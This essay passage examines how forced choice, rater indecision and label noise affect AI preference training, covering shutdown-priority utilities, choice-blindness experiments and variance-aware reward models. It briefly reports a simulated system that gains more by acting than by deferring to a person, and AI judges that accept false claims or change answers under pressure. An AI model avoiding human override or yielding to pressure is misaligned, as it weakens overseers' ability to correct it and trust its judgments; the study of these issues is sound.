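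*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes letting people select both options when they can't rank them. From their answers, a system would learn a set of utility functions, like the student's range of weights for law and art. In a simulation, 100 choices were enough to learn two functions that produce the same kinds of choices. But several functions are harder to estimate than one, so a system that learns this way will be less certain and will more often have to ask people to decide.

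For absolute priority, the paper recommends non-Archimedean utilities, in which no number of small gains adds up to one large one. Its main example is an instruction to shut down, which should outrank any task the AI system is working on. If a developer gave obedience a bonus larger than the value of any single task, a system with many tasks could still gain more by finishing them all than it would lose by ignoring the instruction, so the bonus would have to grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make all other differences in value irrelevant, as with the infinitely valuable forest, and the system could no longer tell a good way of doing its task from a bad one. The paper instead recommends keeping two separate scores and using the second only when the first is tied, as the city official does with deaths and money.

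This removes the unwanted trade-off between a life and other goods, but such a strict rule is hard to apply to risk. Every car journey has some chance of killing someone, so a system that puts "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive at all. The paper considers shutdown an easier case because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences. It leaves how to build such a system to future work.

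A developer also can't learn from votes which values should have top priority. The paper suggests building the priority of shutdown into the system instead of trying to learn it from people's choices. For other values, the developer would have to decide whether raters who say "never" mean it, and the questionnaire experiments show that many people who say it will make exceptions.

Other methods keep the forced vote but drop the single score and estimate a preference for each pair of responses directly. They can therefore store votes of 50, 50 and 95 percent without distortion. Nash learning, which Koriyama and Liang describe, then looks for a mixture of responses that no rival beats on average. If there is no penalty for departing from the original system, any mixture of *x+* and *y* meets this test in the brain scan example, while any mixture that includes *x* fails. This result is sensible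 for raters who can't rank honesty against comfort but do want correct spelling.

Koriyama and Liang consider Nash learning too pessimistic because it optimizes against the worst possible rival. Their alternative starts with one response, moves to another that people tend to prefer, and repeats. They show that when giving each response a single score nearly accounts for the votes, the first round gives nearly the same result as ordinary reward training, and the second captures most of the correction for preferences that don't fit such scores. Both methods still count a guess as a vote, so they can't distinguish raters who are undecided from raters who disagree with each other.

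### The case for making raters choose

The patient who asks about her scan needs a reply even if raters can't compare the possible responses. If raters don't choose between honesty and comfort, the choice will depend on the developer's settings or the system's earlier training. This is a strong reason to want the opinions of raters, who have at least read both responses. But a system can act without a complete ranking. It could ask the patient whether she wants to hear the figures, or give either *x+* or *y*. It needs only the raters' clear judgment that *x* is worse than *x+*.

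A second defense of forced choice is that guesses cancel out over many votes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* opposes forced choice, but one of its results partly supports this defense. The paper considers a rater who settles conflicts between two values by weighing them, with weights that vary a little from one choice to the next. Suppose her weight on honesty averages 0.55, typically straying by 0.1, and the rest goes to comfort.

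| First response's lead on honesty | Its lead on comfort | Its average lead after weighting | How often she chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | 0.4 | 69% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 100% |

With enough votes, the developer can see that she leans toward the first response in both cases, so averaging works for each pair alone. It fails when the developer fits one set of scores to all the pairs, because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that equal leads produce equal vote shares and would treat these two leads as very different.

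Averaging also works only if the guesses are random. People who can't decide may fall back on whatever is easiest to justify, as in the prominence effect. If undecided raters choose the longer response 60 percent of the time, averaging a million votes won't remove that bias, and longer responses will look better than they are.

Forced choice may also make an AI system less likely to let people overrule it. The same paper describes a system that can act, do nothing or leave the decision to a person. Suppose the system estimates that its plan is worth 10 to her, that doing nothing is worth 6, and that she picks the better option 90 percent of the time. Leaving the decision to her is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 on average, so the system does better by acting without her. If she contradicted herself only because earlier questions forced her to rank incomparable options, the system is wrong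 to treat her as unreliable. In 1,000 simulated cases, deferring was never the best option for a system that relied on a single best estimate of the person's preferences, but it sometimes was for systems that tracked their own uncertainty. Developers could therefore reduce this risk by building systems that track their uncertainty, even without changing the raters' answer options, although the paper argues that they should do both.

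Raters may use a "cannot say" button to avoid work, since someone paid per comparison earns more by pressing it than by reading two long answers. No study of these remedies measures how often this would happen, but the concern is reasonable because the share of people who declined to choose in laboratory experiments varied greatly with the format. Developers could check by including pairs where one response is plainly better and seeing who still presses the button.

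The "cannot say" button can also hide weak preferences. If 1,000 raters all lean slightly toward the frank response, most might press the button, and the developer would not learn which way they lean. If the raters had to choose, the vote might be 600 to 400 for the frank response.

Developers can keep both kinds of information by having raters give an answer and mark it if they are unsure, as in the experiment by Cubitt and colleagues. Unsure raters could then say whether the responses seemed equally good or too different to compare, and sure raters could say whether any improvement to the losing response would change their minds. The forced vote would still show which way people lean, and nobody would save time by claiming to be undecided. The extra questions would take time, so a developer with a fixed budget would get fewer comparisons.

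## Evidence of indecision and reversal in AI preference datasets

Developers rarely show a rater the same pair of responses twice, so most preference datasets can't be used to check whether the rater would give the same answer again. Researchers have partly addressed this by repeating questions, secretly swapping people's choices, and comparing several people's votes on the same pair. Much of this work dates from 2025 and 2026, and some of the samples are very small.

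### The same person, asked again

The most direct test comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared two AI responses to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, only one of which drew on personal information about them. They could rate either response as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

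| First answer | Preferred the same response three days later |
|---|---|
| One is slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| One is much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

Random choices between two responses would match the first answer half the time, so the slight preferences were hardly more stable than guesses. A quarter of the strong preferences also changed within three days. Some of these people may only have moved to "about the same" rather than reversed their preference, and ten people are too few for a precise estimate. The researchers then tested their reward model only on strong preferences, which gave them a clearer signal but excluded the close calls.

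Other judgments are more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters saw some pairs again after a long delay and in the opposite order, and their scores moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on three five-point scales. They rated qualities such as the form and meaning of the responses, which may be easier to judge consistently than which response is better.

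Larger datasets sometimes contain accidental repeats, where one person has separately scored two items with nearly the same meaning. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, used software to find such repeats in two datasets. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training an AI system on people's judgments of its responses.) In PRISM, people score AI responses, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful a request to an AI system is, from 0 to 100. The researchers called a pair of scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

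| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar items scored by one person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median rater | 56% | 37% |

The 36 percent figure is a poor measure of inconsistency. Of the 673 PluriHarms pairs, 392 paired a more harmful request with a less harmful one, so people had good reason to score them differently. The 281 pairs of equivalent requests are more informative. Scores differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of them, and by more than 30 in 17 percent. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. These rates are best treated as approximate because the published counts are inconsistent. The detailed breakdown implies that about 370 of the PluriHarms pairs differed by more than 15 points, not 240.

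In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs involved exactly the same question and response. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four behavioral categories.

| Category | What the rater is doing | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without a real opinion | 25 | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | Forming an opinion on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
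| Measurement artifact | Misreading the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the question, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | Working out a real opinion | 1 | Agreement with a harsh remark about people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers assigned these categories largely by content. They assumed that nobody has a real opinion about a greeting, so they counted an unstable score for one as a non-attitude. The labels are therefore plausible guesses about what raters were thinking. None of the four covers a rater who has considered two values and could not rank them. The reply about Kanye could look fair or evasive. A rater who can't rank fairness against directness might score it 87 one day and 54 another, but so might a rater who noticed the evasion only on the second reading.

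A changed score is also weaker evidence of reversal than a changed choice. Someone who gives a greeting 50 points one day and 100 another may have used the scale differently, and might prefer that greeting to a rude one on both days.

Flanigan and Si describe how people can also seem inconsistent, without being so, when their priorities concern a whole set of decisions. For example, someone who wants self-driving cars not to put most of the risk on one group can't say whom a car should spare in a single case until she knows what it does in the others. If a researcher shows her one case at a time, she has to guess about the rest, and her answers may conflict even though her aim is clear. Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities of this kind can't be detected from separate comparisons, however many a researcher collects.

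Inconsistent raters can change a dataset's labels. In PluriHarms, raters who were more inconsistent than the median gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency is biased toward permissiveness. But a rater who scores nearly everything above 90 has no room to differ from herself by 15 points, so strict raters would look more consistent even if they were no more careful. The researchers leave open whether removing any raters would improve a reward model. They also found that raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't use them to screen raters in advance.

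### Raters who defend a choice they didn't make

In 2005, the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they preferred and then secretly handed them the other photograph. People noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they had chosen the face they had rejected. Researchers call this choice blindness. In later experiments on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

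Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used the same trick on 50 people comparing AI responses. After each choice, participants saw the response they had picked and explained why it was better. Four times per participant, the page instead showed the rejected response under a heading saying they had selected it. Participants missed 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen a response explaining how the name "morning star" passed from the planet Venus to Lucifer. When shown the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, this participant praised it as specific and accurate.

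The 91 percent is not an error rate for preference data, because participants had already made their choice before the swap, and an ordinary rating platform would have recorded it correctly. Participants also saw only one response on the second page, so they had to recognize an unfamiliar text from memory. They could forget which response they had preferred and still have had good reasons for preferring it. Some participants gave reasons that fit their original choice while looking at the wrong response.

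The experiment weakens the case for studying hard choices by asking raters for their reasons. If people can give fluent reasons for a choice they didn't make, a rater's note that she "weighed honesty against comfort" is poor evidence that she did so when choosing.

AI systems used as judges have similar problems. Wu politely but falsely told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost always objected when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the models had given their choice without reasons, some objected much less often, and DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 52 percent of the time instead of 1.5 percent. In a separate test, Wu described the models' choices correctly but pressed them to change their answers, and the typical model did so 91 percent of the time.

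### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu tested the effect of bad labels by swapping the winner and loser in some pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, and training reward models of two sizes on the altered data. The smaller model had 86 million parameters and the larger had 2 billion. The average gap between the scores of winning and losing responses fell by half when 16 percent of the labels were swapped for the smaller model, and 33 percent for the larger one. Swapping 10 percent of the labels reduced the share of pairs in which the model picked the right winner by less than one percentage point, so a developer who checked only this figure would probably miss the problem.

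Part of the reduction in the gap follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. If 95 percent of raters prefer one response, the gap is 2.94. Swapping 16 percent of the labels lowers that share to about 80 percent, and the correct gap for this noisier vote is 1.4.

The damage depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model's predicted winner changed in 40 percent of cases, compared with 23 percent for the pairs with the largest gaps. Undecided raters probably guess mostly on close pairs, where wrong labels affect a reward model most. But the test overstates the effect of guessing, because a rater who guesses on 30 percent of pairs will pick each response about half the time, which is like swapping 15 percent of the labels. A guess also isn't an error if the two responses have no ranking.

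Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate responses. When half the labels were wrong, a model trained on clean labels scored the chosen response no higher than one picked at random. The faulty model's own scores for its choices still rose with more candidates. Its scores also depended more on length, so training on noise didn't simply make them random.

### When raters disagree with each other

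Disagreement is easier to measure than indecision, because some datasets collect several votes on each pair of responses. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) examined two of these datasets: MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 with three to five. The study counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who thought it significantly better.

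Three of the authors then read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, often more than one for each pair. The most common were these:

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
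| Taste, as in poems and stories | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

For example, someone asked an AI system whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response ran to 356 words and the other to 53. Raters who want a thorough answer will disagree with raters who want a quick one, and neither group is mistaken.

An even split can also come from two groups of raters with firm, opposing preferences. Four raters who are torn and have no ranking of the replies can still vote unanimously if each picks the long one because it is easier to defend. Disagreement between people is therefore almost no evidence of incomparability within one person. Repeated questions and the small-improvement test would help distinguish these cases, but MultiPref and HelpSteer2 include neither.

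Disagreement still matters for training, because reward models can score one response well above the other even when raters are split. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict HelpSteer2's scores, which run from 1 to 5, and measured the average gap between the two responses' predicted scores. The gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called it a tie. When raters strongly disagreed, it was 1.34, much closer to agreement than to a tie. Standard reward models were also slightly worse than chance at telling pairs that split raters from pairs they agreed on. AI judges picked winners about as often for both kinds of pair. On MultiPref, one did so in 74 percent of pairs where raters diverged and 73 percent of pairs where they agreed.

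An AI judge can hide disagreement about refusals by favoring one side. When raters disagreed over whether an AI system should have complied with a request, the AI judge favored the compliant response in 68 percent of cases and the refusal in 18 percent. Zhang and colleagues also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a public test that uses an AI judge. On 21 of them, some systems complied and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance in all 21.

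### Reward models with a spread

One way to handle disagreement is to give each AI response two numbers, an average score and a spread that shows how much people's opinions of it vary. Zhang and colleagues built such a model and found that it picked the preferred response about as accurately as an ordinary model. It was better at identifying pairs that divided people, but still far from reliable. Given one such pair and one on which people agreed, it would identify the divisive pair about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

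Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain why votes alone can't determine both numbers. If responses *x* and *y* have average scores *r* and spreads *s*, the chance that a rater prefers *x* is

Φ((*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)) / √(*s*(*x*)² + *s*(*y*)²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the formula predicts that 76 percent prefer *x*. If the averages differ by 2 and both spreads are 2, it also predicts 76 percent. Doubling every average and every spread never changes a prediction, so no number of votes can show which version is right.

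One proposed solution is to add two labels to each response, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the low bar is at −1 and the high bar is at 1. A response that clears the low bar 84 percent of the time and the high bar 50 percent of the time must have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. A response that clears the low bar 98 percent of the time and the high bar 2 percent of the time must have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of only 0.5, because nearly every opinion falls between the bars.

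Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with split votes. When they trained on MultiPref, the method raised accuracy on a standard test of reward models from 72 percent to between 78 and 82 percent. On a second test, one version scored 58 percent, slightly below the ordinary model's 59. The labels for the two bars came from other reward models and AI judges, so the spreads may partly reflect how hard an AI judge's score is to predict, rather than how much human opinions vary.

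A spread is useful, but it can't distinguish raters who firmly disagree from raters who are undecided, and the average scores still rank every response. Developers must also decide how to treat a large spread. Fang and colleagues got better results by penalizing it, which favors responses that few people dislike. In the earlier example of a patient's brain scan, that might mean never giving the survival figures bluntly, even to patients who want them.

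### Changing the raters, or discounting them

A developer could change how people answer to fit the preference model, instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a simple game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin, and earns 50 for reaching its goal. People compared two short stretches of driving, which can be judged by adding up the points or by measuring how far each move fell short of the best available one. The second method can favor a vehicle that has earned little so far but is heading straight for the goal. The researchers tried to push different groups toward one method or the other.

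| What the researchers changed | People in each group | Toward adding up points | Toward judging the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant total beside each path | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Taught people the method | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Taught the method in one game and tested people in another | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
| Only reworded the question | 9 | Small shift | No significant shift |

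The rewording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about immediate outcomes or about good decisions. In a version of the game that involved chance, the rewording did not significantly shift people toward the intended method, but one wording moved them toward a method it wasn't meant to encourage. Changing a few words can therefore change what a dataset records, sometimes in unintended ways.

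Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That distinction holds in a game where the points are known. But when a rater compares honesty with comfort, nobody has told her what each is worth. Training her to add them up could replace her judgment with the developer's, when she may have been right not to add them up. The researchers also left out every answer of "can't tell", so their results don't cover the answers most relevant to incomparability.

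A second approach keeps every answer but gives some less weight. The Bradley–Terry formula can multiply the gap between two responses' scores by a number, β, which developers usually fix at 1. With a gap of 2, lowering β to 0.1 cuts the predicted share of raters who choose the better response from 88 to 55 percent, so a single vote is weak evidence of which response is better and has little influence on training. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting β separately for each comparison. An AI judge estimates the chance that a cognitive bias explains the rater's choice, and the higher the estimate, the lower the β.

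The researchers tested the idea on about 29,000 multiple-choice problems designed to lead people into known errors. In a famous one, people read about a politically active woman named Linda and say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers generated the labels themselves, without raters, and made the biased answer win three times out of four. Before any training, the AI system gave the correct answer 42 percent of the time. Training with a fixed β of 1 reduced this to about 2 percent, while the adjusted β raised it to 68 percent. The improvement depended heavily on how well the judge recognized each bias. For the 21 kinds of bias it recognized best, accuracy was more than 80 points higher than with the fixed β, but for the four it recognized worst, the difference was at most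 one point.

Unlike these problems, many moral choices have no right answer. Suppose a rater prefers a response advising against a vaccination program that would kill some children but save more. An AI judge might well attribute this to omission bias and treat her as irrational. But she might be following a rule against killing that she has thought about and would defend. Lowering β to correct her supposed error would then remove a moral view from the data.

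Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. But researchers have also studied omission bias in experiments for decades, and they still disagree about when it is a mistake. It would be fairer to go back to the rater with a counterexample, as Baron and Leshner did in their questionnaires, and reduce the weight of her answer only if she withdrew it.

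Letting raters report indecision might take less work than either approach. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, a learning system needed considerably fewer questions when people could say they were torn or indifferent, because these answers show that the considerations are closely balanced or hardly matter. Even a single "undecided" option that combined the two helped.

### No dataset of refusals

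No known preference dataset for AI training records when a rater refuses to compare two responses because a sacred value is at stake. MultiPref includes many AI responses that refuse a request, but a rater who prefers one of them has still compared the two responses. Its tie option doesn't capture a refusal to compare either, because a rater who finds both responses unacceptable has no reason to call them equally good.

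*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) comes close to providing evidence of indecision. Its 31 participants each took part in one of two experiments on moral dilemmas. Some chose between the two original options, while others could also choose a compromise or an option that reframed the problem. Everyone had to select one option, so the data don't distinguish people who liked the compromise from people who rejected the whole choice.

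Researchers also tend to remove hard cases before anyone can study them. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to obtain the individual votes to restore them. Yet they recommend removing divisive prompts from tests that use AI judges. Each exclusion makes sense if the goal is a clean measurement, but together they make raters look more decided than they are.

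### How far comparisons shape a model's trade-offs

Flawed comparisons matter less if a trained system's trade-offs come mainly from elsewhere. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied one such trade-off, between telling the truth and being kind. Someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. People who want to be both honest and kind often say something like "not amazing". Psychologists explain these answers with a formula:

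value of a remark = *a* × information + *b* × kindness + *c* × impression

The last term measures how well the remark shows the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants others to see. Researchers can estimate the weights *a*, *b* and *c* from the remarks an AI system chooses.

Murthy and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with every combination of two feedback datasets and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback, a set of AI-generated judgments that stresses truthfulness and following instructions, moved both models toward information, while the human comparisons in HH-RLHF moved them toward kindness. But Qwen put more weight on information than Llama with either dataset, and the two never converged. The researchers conclude that the starting model and its pretraining data, the text it learned from before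 any feedback, may matter more than the feedback dataset. They also cite a 2026 study by Brian Christian and colleagues that traced value biases in reward models to the pretrained models they were built on.

This is some reassurance that a few thousand forced guesses won't determine an AI system's values, though the evidence is limited. Each model saw its feedback data only once. Their makers had also trained both models to follow instructions beforehand, which usually involves preference data, so some of the apparent influence of pretraining may come from earlier raters.

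Instructions can also shift the balance. When Murthy and colleagues told commercial systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative or to make someone feel good, the weights shifted much more than people's do under similar instructions. A developer's written instructions could therefore outweigh raters' choices, at least for politeness. It is unclear whether this also applies to trading a life against money, because the formula, like the choice models used in policy surveys, would assign a finite weight even to a value with absolute priority.
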